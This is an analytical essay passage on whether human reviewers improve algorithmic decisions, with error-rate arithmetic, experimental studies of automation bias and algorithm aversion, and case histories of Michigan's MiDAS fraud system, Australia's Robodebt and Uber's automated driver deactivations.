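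This reply undermines only part of the preference for human decisions. The illusion can't explain why students paid for a human who could depart from the rule, since they knew exactly how the computer would apply it. The reply also doesn't apply to people who want someone to answer for the decision. Bonezzi and colleagues claim only that projection explains some of the difference.

People can also predict things that they can't explain. Few people could describe how a lock works, but they can still use one. The passenger who paid cash may not know how an officer weighs one fact against another, but she can reasonably expect her father's illness to matter to him because it would matter to her. This kind of projection is a good guide only when the decision-maker thinks like the person affected. If an asylum seeker in San Francisco assumed that judges would decide as she would, she would be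 wrong about the judge who granted almost every claim, the one who refused almost all of them, or both.

A more serious problem is that a little human involvement may be enough to satisfy people's preference for human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated an official who usually relies on the algorithm about as fair as one who does all the work himself. An agency that cared only about such ratings could automate nearly everything and have an official review cases only occasionally. People whose cases he didn't review would get no benefit from his involvement. Green similarly worries that a promise of human oversight can make people accept a bad tool.

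Nobody had deceived the participants. They knew that the official reviewed only some of the cases and that he could overrule the algorithm, and they may have reasonably assumed that he picked the doubtful ones. But "some" could mean half the cases or one in a thousand, and a real agency might not even disclose that its officials review only some cases.

Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the official opens one file in a hundred and has never changed an outcome. If those participants rated the procedure no higher than full automation, an agency could gain from having such an official only by not telling people how little the official does. Agencies could misuse reasons in the same way, since a phrase about applicable regulations improved ratings but gave the mother nothing she could act on. High ratings therefore can't prove that an institution treats people fairly,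 and they matter less than whether people would still be satisfied if they knew how it makes decisions.

An agency also can't tell from the average rating whose preference it is satisfying. In the hiring study, people wanted the biased human when they expected to benefit from the bias. An employer has no reason to respect that wish, because another applicant would lose the job as a result. Searches are different, because an officer who lets one passenger go doesn't have to search someone else instead. But if most passengers expect officers to be kind to them and a minority expects suspicion, following the majority's preference would leave the minority with the decision-maker they have most reason to fear.

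An authority could reduce this problem by letting each flagged passenger choose between an officer's judgement and a fixed procedure. That would respect both preferences, but passengers would need to know something about the error rates to choose well, and smugglers who can lie convincingly would choose the officer.

If the authority has to choose one system for everybody, the case for following the public's preference for officers depends largely on how much extra harm they would do. If officers and software make the same mistakes and burden the same groups, the preference seems a good enough reason to pay officers' salaries. But if officers would search 1,300 innocent passengers a month to catch as many smugglers as the software catches by searching 1,000, following the preference would mean 300 extra searches a month. Passengers who knew this might still want officers, but the innocent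 people in those extra searches could fairly object that other travellers' comfort was a poor reason to search them.

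## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Officers who would pick more innocent people to search than the software does might still be useful as its reviewers, as long as they intervene mostly when it is wrong. How reliably they have to do that depends on how often the software makes mistakes.

Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. Reviewers overturn a share s of those errors, and they also overturn a share f of the correct outputs. If each case has only two possible outcomes, such as searching a passenger or letting her through, then overturning an error always corrects it. The share of wrong decisions after review is

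e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are the ones reviewers miss plus the ones they add. Review reduces the total only if e · s is greater than (1 − e) · f, where e is the machine's error rate, s is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they overturn. The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases if reviewers catch 40% of the errors and overturn 3% of the correct outputs.

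| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 (14.4%) |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 (5.85%) |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 (3.57%) |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but in the second and third rows they do more harm than good because they have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Their review is harmful overall when the machine's error rate is below f / (s + f), which is about 7% for these reviewers.

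Software that keeps improving will eventually pass that point. An agency might test its reviewers while the software is wrong a fifth of the time, find that they help, and never test them again. A few versions later, the same people working in the same way could be making the agency's decisions worse. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, reviewers who catch 40% of errors will add more errors than they remove if they overturn more than about one correct output in 250. They may also catch a smaller share of the errors than before, since the mistakes that remain are probably hard to spot.

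The relevant error rate is the one among the cases reviewers see. In the earlier example of an airport with ten smugglers, the software classified 99% of passengers correctly, yet about 99% of the people it flagged were innocent. Someone who reviews only those flagged passengers could hardly make the flags less accurate. A recruiter who never opens low-scoring applications catches none of the errors among them.

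The formula also counts all errors as equally bad. In the second row of the table, reviewers add 285 errors and correct 200, so review would still be worthwhile if each corrected error did about one and a half times as much harm as each added one. A benefits agency might reasonably think so if the corrected errors would have cut off innocent people's income and the added ones let fraudsters collect benefits for another month.

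### A hotline with a faulty score

Researchers rarely get to see how reviewers respond to errors in a real system, because nobody would deliberately give child-protection staff wrong information. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, received wrong information by accident. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the risk that a child would have to be taken from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

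A technical fault then fed the software some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) works out what the scores should have been and compares them with what staff did up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. So staff had noticed real danger in cases whose displayed scores were too low.

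They did less well with the mandatory label. They rejected 43% of the mistaken labels but also 34% of all labels, so a rejection was only a weak sign that the score was wrong. These percentages only approximate s and f, because dropping a correctly scored case wasn't necessarily a mistake. Even a correct score was only a prediction, and the county expected staff to consider other things, such as what the caller had told them. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones and would have been hard for anyone to question.

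De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, so people hired later might not do as well.

### Following too much and trusting too little

Automation bias lowers s in the formula, because reviewers who defer to the software miss its errors. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard software after seeing it make mistakes, raises f.

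According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias concerns tasks like flying a plane or diagnosing a disease, where the right answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in predictions of what people will do, such as whether a student will succeed or a defendant will come back to court. Decisions about loans, jobs and bail are largely predictions, so the people reviewing them may reject a lot of good advice, which is a separate problem from the usual worry that they will approve everything.

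Experiments that test people alone, software alone and the two together can show the net effect of these failures. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combinations it examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences in performance in units of standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

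On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, letting a person make the final decision made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

One set of experiments shows this especially clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks.

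| | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate, e, was 27% in both tasks, so the difference in results comes entirely from s and f. For the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, because they had to gain 17 of the 27 points available even if they never spoiled a right answer. For the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers, and more if they also corrected any wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for judging when the AI is wrong.

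Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the pattern is the same with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. AI agents did the searching, reading and calculating, and the researchers checked samples of the work. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

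The second figure is the relevant one for human review, but the evidence for it is weaker. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone, and the experiments covered many tasks, including writing, with widely varying results. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research now show that giving a human the final say has tended to make results worse when the software outperforms the person. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review for accuracy, because agencies usually expect their software to outperform their staff.

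### Judges who see a risk score

Most of these experiments took place outside real institutions, with participants who had little at stake. Researchers have also run randomised trials with judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to score how likely they are to miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a trial there, the judge received the scores and recommendation only in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as apparently the first real-world trial of its kind in criminal justice.

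Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, and in about 25% when the judge had. When they differed, the tool had usually recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it.

Nobody knows what the people who had to pay bail would have done if released without it. But because the selection was random, the two sets of defendants were alike, and the researchers could work out how much the tool changed the judge's error rate. They found no significant change. They could also calculate limits on how well the tool would have done if courts had always followed it. It would have predicted missed court dates and violent crime less accurately than the judge, mainly because it recommended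 bail for people who didn't need it.

The tool didn't help the judge, but the judge improved on the tool by disagreeing with it, which is what human review is supposed to do. The researchers also tried replacing the judge with a language model, and it too did worse than the judge. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

This seems to contradict the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies involved different courts and algorithms, and one county can't represent them all. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed mostly American research, published between 2010 and 2025, on risk tools in criminal courts. It found that judges often override the tools, that the tools have had modest effects at most, and that there is little evidence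 on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

Results may be mixed partly because the tools aren't very good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools used before trial. Given one defendant who goes on to fail and one who doesn't, these tools score the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most are simple formulas with a handful of factors. Such tools leave reviewers many errors to correct, so a judge who improves on them might not improve on software that was rarely wrong.

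Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also distinguish two reasons a judge may disagree with a tool. The judge may have relevant information that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, or may be responding to noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. Better information raises s and noise raises f, but in both cases the judge feels that the score doesn't fit this person. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a trial in Utah in which the researchers could see all the information the judges had, which should make it easier to tell the two apart.

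### When overrides add bias

Human review can reduce errors and still treat groups less equally than the software did. Suppose software wrongly flags 1,000 passengers from each of two ethnic groups, and reviewers clear 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The reviewers have halved the number of mistakes, from 2,000 to 1,000, but 600 of the people wrongly searched now come from the second group and 400 from the first.

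The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The researchers had first asked 528 other people to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose between pairs of these people as employees or borrowers, and earned more if they chose well.

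Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't change how closely people followed the grades. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but with the generic system they favoured men and became biased against Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap, but participants still preferred people from their own country.

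When the software rated one candidate clearly higher, participants chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants rejected much of the advice, including good advice, but the discriminatory part still influenced them. Human oversight failed even though the overseers were experienced, free to disagree, and aware of the problem.

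Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people selectively follow advice that fits a stereotype. Participants in their experiments saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

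In practice, human overrides have sometimes widened racial gaps, but not always. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk score if the defendant was Black. These overrides helped widen the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores. On the Allegheny child welfare hotline, by contrast, staff were about equally willing to follow the score for Black and white children, and the gap between the groups narrowed slightly.

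Telling reviewers how biased the software is might help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 Americans without legal training decide whether to grant parole. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI system's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's racial bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts.

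Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, and the charts didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the recommendations. But the average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with a recommendation and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

The design makes that hard to accept. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and gaps measured over fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time about everyone would on average show gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The participants' gaps were about the same or a little smaller, so the fall could be due to chance alone. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation in advance that led them to think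 the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but a new experiment with equal numbers would be more convincing.

The experiment's recommendations were designed to be right exactly half the time. The rates at which participants agreed with them and decided correctly imply that participants rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and almost a third of the right ones. Reviewers who did the same would improve a tool's accuracy only if it was wrong more than about 39% of the time. Participants might have trusted a better tool more, but these figures give no evidence that they could have distinguished its errors from its correct recommendations.

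### Why counting overrides doesn't settle it

Agencies often know how many outputs their reviewers overturn but not how many of those outputs were wrong. The override rate is

e · s + (1 − e)f

which mixes corrected errors with spoiled successes. Suppose two agencies each have an override rate of 1%.

| | Software's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Errors after review |
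|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Agency B | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 19.8% |

Suppose Agency A has excellent software and excellent reviewers, who rarely need to override it. Agency B's reviewers also approve almost everything, but a fifth of its decisions are wrong. A regulator who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two agencies apart, and one who demanded a higher rate would push Agency A's reviewers to overturn correct decisions.

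A high override rate can also be misleading. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overruled the software very often and mostly lost money by doing so, while the judge in Dane County disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations and made better decisions than the ones recommended. The German passenger unit's 59% discard rate could reflect good or bad decisions.

Some patterns in the overrides are more informative than the overall rate. If reviewers overturn 1% of outputs in quiet weeks and almost none in busy ones, they are probably approving cases without reading them when the queue is long. If the rate doesn't change after a fault makes the software much worse, they aren't catching the new errors. On the Allegheny hotline, the useful evidence was that staff treated correct and incorrect scores differently, which the overall rate would not have shown.

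### What helps reviewers

Reviewers seem to benefit most from having facts that the software lacks. The hotline staff had heard the caller, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same six characteristics as the generic system and could add only their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants thought they were better than software at judging someone's particular situation. That may have been true in their jobs, but the experiment did not include particular situations for them to judge.

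An agency can also ask reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the software's. This stops the output from shaping how they read the file and prevents them from approving a case they haven't considered. This approach, which *Unequal Uncertainty* calls *delayed predictions*, is one of several ways to slow reviewers down at the right moment.

The agency then has to decide what to do when the reviewer and the software disagree. Suppose a reviewer who decides independently is right in 80% of cases, and the software is right in 95%. If her answer always prevailed, 20% of decisions would be wrong and the software would be pointless. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 2,300 of 10,000 cases, and the software will be wrong in 400 of those, or about 17%. In the 7,700 cases where they agree, only 100 decisions will be wrong. Disagreement therefore justifies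 having someone else look more closely at the case, but not overruling the software straight away.

Reviewers need time to catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complicated tasks increase over-reliance on software, and that having to account for decisions reduces it. Looking up a family's records takes longer than reading a score, so if a manager halves the time for each case, reviewers may skip the step that catches errors, even though they still approve each decision.

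Explaining the output is a less dependable remedy. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites several studies in which people accepted recommendations, right or wrong, more readily when the software explained them. The first analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 update found that people gained more from generative AI when its output included explanations, but this gain was relative to people working alone. A persuasive explanation can also raise average performance while making the remaining errors harder to notice.

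To learn whether review works, an agency can plant test cases with known answers among the real ones. It needs to plant correct outputs as well as errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It also needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. If she catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Reviewers overturn correct outputs less often, so measuring that rate takes even more cases. The test can't include software errors that nobody has thought of, and reviewers may do worse on those.

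Test cases would also give reviewers feedback, which they often lack. The professionals interviewed for the Joint Research Centre complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers guidance and data on their performance and possible biases. A reviewer who learns that she clears 60% of innocent travellers from one group and 40% from another can try to correct the difference.

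### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If human review does harm where software is nearly always right, an agency can automate those cases and send the rest to reviewers. This works if the software can identify its doubtful outputs. Many systems estimate a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Confidence is lowest when the estimate is near 50% and highest when it is near 0% or 100%.

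Suppose the software with a 5% error rate from the beginning of the section is confident in 8,000 of 10,000 cases and wrong in 80 of those, and is wrong in 420 of the other 2,000. When reviewers with s = 40% and f = 3% checked everything, they raised the number of errors from 500 to 585. If they check only the 2,000 uncertain cases, they correct 168 errors and add about 47, so the total falls from 500 to about 379. They also review a fifth as many cases, so they could spend five times as long on each, which might improve their judgement.

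Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work than in those where both did all of it. The division of work may not have caused the difference, since the experiments differed in other ways too. Dividing a task into parts also isn't quite the same as dividing cases. Referral also helps only if reviewers are still useful in the uncertain cases, and the software may be uncertain because the case is hard for anyone. When a lender's system gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, a loan officer can't know the outcome either, and may only replace an accurate probability with a guess.

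Referral can also be unfair. Systems tend to be least certain about groups that are rare in their data, so a rule that refers uncertain cases will refer a larger share of people from those groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that two equally creditworthy applicants could then face different procedures. One gets a quick, consistent answer, while the other waits longer for a result that depends on which loan officer picks up her file. Whether the second applicant is better off with a human decision depends on the loan officer's skill and prejudice, although she would be the lucky one in the earlier argument over a right to a human decision.

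The paper compares two ways to handle uncertain predictions. The system can withhold the prediction, so that the reviewer decides unaided, or show it with a warning. Withholding it guarantees an independent judgement but discards any useful information in the prediction. The paper favours the warning on legal grounds but leaves open whether it leads to better decisions, partly because people find information about uncertainty hard to interpret. The system's confidence estimates can also be wrong for particular groups. Predictions made with 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time across the population but only 70% of the time for recent immigrants, whose doubtful cases would then be treated as certain.

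A method developed by Bradley Rava and colleagues tries to deal with this by controlling the error rate in each group separately. The University of Sydney's *Fairness control for risky artificial intelligence decision making* explains it with face recognition at Sydney's airport. A system could meet a guarantee that no more than 5% of the people it identifies as criminals are innocent, even if nearly all the innocent ones belong to one minority. Under the new method, the software identifies someone only if it can keep such errors below the limit in every group, and airport staff handle the others. The guarantee covers only the software's decisions. The staff could still make more mistakes about one group than another, and they may see more people from whichever group is harder for the software to identify.

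No version of referral catches errors the software is confident about. A system that learned from past smuggling cases could, with high confidence, flag a passenger who bought a last-minute, one-way ticket in cash, because the booking doesn't show that her father is sick. It would refer bookings with mixed signals to a reviewer but send her straight to a search. An agency can find such errors by also sending reviewers a random sample of the confident cases, with a chance to question the passengers. If it checks 500 a month and finds the software wrong in 5, it has a rough estimate of the error rate it needs for the formula. Officers will still search most passengers like her until someone uses those five cases to change the rule.

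## What happened when the human check was removed

An organisation may conclude that it would do better without human reviewers, because they cost money and can make an accurate system's decisions worse. Michigan's unemployment agency, Australia's welfare department and Uber all let software act against people before anyone had considered the individual case. Courts, regulators or official inquiries have since condemned all three. It is less clear that removing human review caused the harm, because a caseworker who has to apply a bad rule will reach the same bad result.

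### Fraud findings in Michigan

Until October 2013, staff at Michigan's unemployment agency decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. Then a program called MiDAS took over much of the work. It compared what claimants said they had earned with what their employers reported, and if the figures didn't match, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud and impose a penalty. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup until August 2015 and reopened cases from as far back as 2007. According to the Associated Press (2017), the penalties were 400%, so someone accused of wrongly collecting $2,000 could owe another $8,000.

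Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, who had a part-time job while she collected benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer reported what she actually earned each week. For example, if she earned $100 one week and $300 the next, she would have reported $200 for both. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end. A caseworker who phoned her could probably have settled the matter in a few minutes.

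The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings. The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues quote for software acting alone comes from an early stage of that review, covering about 22,000 cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final count.

| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
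|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 34,000 findings made by software alone and 10,000 in which an investigator had taken part. It said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The investigators were not necessarily responsible for the whole difference. Their cases had also included contact with the claimant, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and people who answer official letters may differ from people who never receive them.

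In most of the reversed fraud findings, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS could establish that two figures differed, but whether that was fraud depended on why they differed. An investigator can at least sometimes tell a misunderstanding from a lie by asking the claimant, so a human check would probably have prevented many of these findings.

The investigators' own mistakes mostly came from a different source, averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the first 14,454 of their cases that the agency re-examined. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals involved findings based on this averaging. Under this method, a woman who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of the quarter and then lost her job would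 seem to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor disallowed the practice.

Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the findings it re-examined, instead of 47.5%. So the investigators seem to have done fairly well except where the agency's method misled them. Some of the people the agency cleared may have been people who did hide wages, because it reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't.

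Appeals did little to expose the problem. Claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the agency failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Those who did appeal usually won, and only 8% of appeals left the fraud finding intact.

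A federal lawsuit and pressure from Congressman Sander Levin helped bring about the full re-examination. The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes. The fund that received its penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A new state law requires a human to verify every finding of fraud, which should help people like Martin but would not have helped the claimants whose wages the investigators averaged.

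### Robodebt

Australian officials had long checked the income that benefit recipients reported against tax records. Before 2015, staff investigated only the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 a year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes the old procedure in an overview quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to provide exact pay details.

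Robodebt, the public's name for the new scheme, replaced most of this work with a calculation. Software averaged the income in the tax records, so it treated 13,000 dollars earned in one summer as 500 dollars every fortnight. Suppose a student earned that money in six fortnights and claimed benefits for the other 20, and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the software would calculate that the government had overpaid her by 200 dollars a fortnight, or 4,000 dollars in total, and could add a 10% penalty. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

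She then had to prove the calculation wrong. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most people wouldn't reply. When people didn't reply, the department averaged their income and raised the debt. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

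In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

Newspapers reported many obviously wrong debts within months of the scheme's expansion in September 2016, yet it continued until November 2019. One reason is that an official misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, and he reported in April 2017 that the system was raising accurate debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that the official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as had another official who misled a second department while the scheme was being prepared. It cleared four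 other people.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because its members saw that an average can't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department reworked those people's debts using other evidence but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. These appeals revealed an error in the whole system, as Citron hoped challenges would, but the department didn't want to act on it. It stopped averaging only after two recipients went to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General advised that averages alone couldn't establish a debt.

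The Royal Commission's report calls "removing the human element" a "key factor in the harm", according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Under the old process, an officer would have asked the employer and found out what the recipient had earned. But Australian law bases these benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so raising a debt from an average alone was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" as the first version of the scheme. In that version, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond, so a reviewer with the same instructions would also have approved the 4,000-dollar debt.

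Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging.

The old investigations limited how many people the department could wrong. Staff used to review 20,000 files a year, so the 866,857 mismatches the government planned to examine from three financial years would have taken them more than 43 years. The online system sent out 20,000 letters a week. If the law had required a proper investigation of each case, the department couldn't have afforded to pursue most of these people. This protection is clumsy because it also spares people who really owe money, but the Commission thought the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money owed.

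The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It called for a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a public body to audit such systems. Neither recommendation requires a human to decide each case. These remedies mostly reflect the view that institutions owe people reasons and a way to contest decisions, although elsewhere the Commission asked for more face-to-face help for vulnerable recipients.

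Compensation is still under way. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation, in addition to refunds and an earlier settlement of about A$112 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Those who made repayments can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

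### Uber's deactivated drivers

At a traditional taxi firm, a manager who suspects a driver of padding fares has to take him off the rota in person, and will probably hear his side of the story. Uber automated part of that job. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch data protection authority's findings on incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers couldn't earn anything through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

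The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to France's data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for the automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber has stopped these practices but has appealed, so the courts may reduce or overturn the fine.

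Uber disputes important parts of this account, as Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it didn't close those accounts permanently without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so the total number of drivers who lost income remains unclear.

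There is a reasonable case for letting software suspend an account temporarily. Banks block cards in a similar way, because a thief could empty the account while a reviewer is still reading the file. Whether this is fair to a driver depends mainly on how soon somebody listens to him. If Uber restores his account in twenty minutes, he has lost a fare, but after two weeks he may be unable to pay his rent. Uber said that suspensions were "usually" brief, which means some drivers waited longer.

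Uber had already lost an argument about human review in a separate Dutch case. Several drivers had sued after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had examined the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, which this report calls rubber-stamping, and therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated.

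A real reviewer could have helped drivers suspected of overcharging more than drivers with low ratings. Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A reviewer who asked such a driver about his route might have learned that the police had closed a road. Low ratings are harder to check. If passengers mark a driver down for his accent, each rating looks ordinary on its own, and the reviewer sees the same poor average that the software used.

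The published findings cover how Uber made its decisions but don't include an error rate like Michigan's. Someone who judges decision-makers only by their mistakes would want that rate before calling the deactivations unfair. Someone who thinks people are owed a hearing would call them unfair because drivers lost their income before anyone asked them a question, even if most of them had cheated.

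### How cheap accusations change who gets accused

In all three cases, the software relied on a weak *proxy*, a measurement that stands in for what the organisation wants to know. Michigan used mismatched wages to detect fraud, and Australia used an average to estimate fortnightly income. Weak proxies aren't a problem in themselves, and Australian officials had used mismatches for years to decide which files to open. The harm came when the department began claiming the money without first looking for better evidence.

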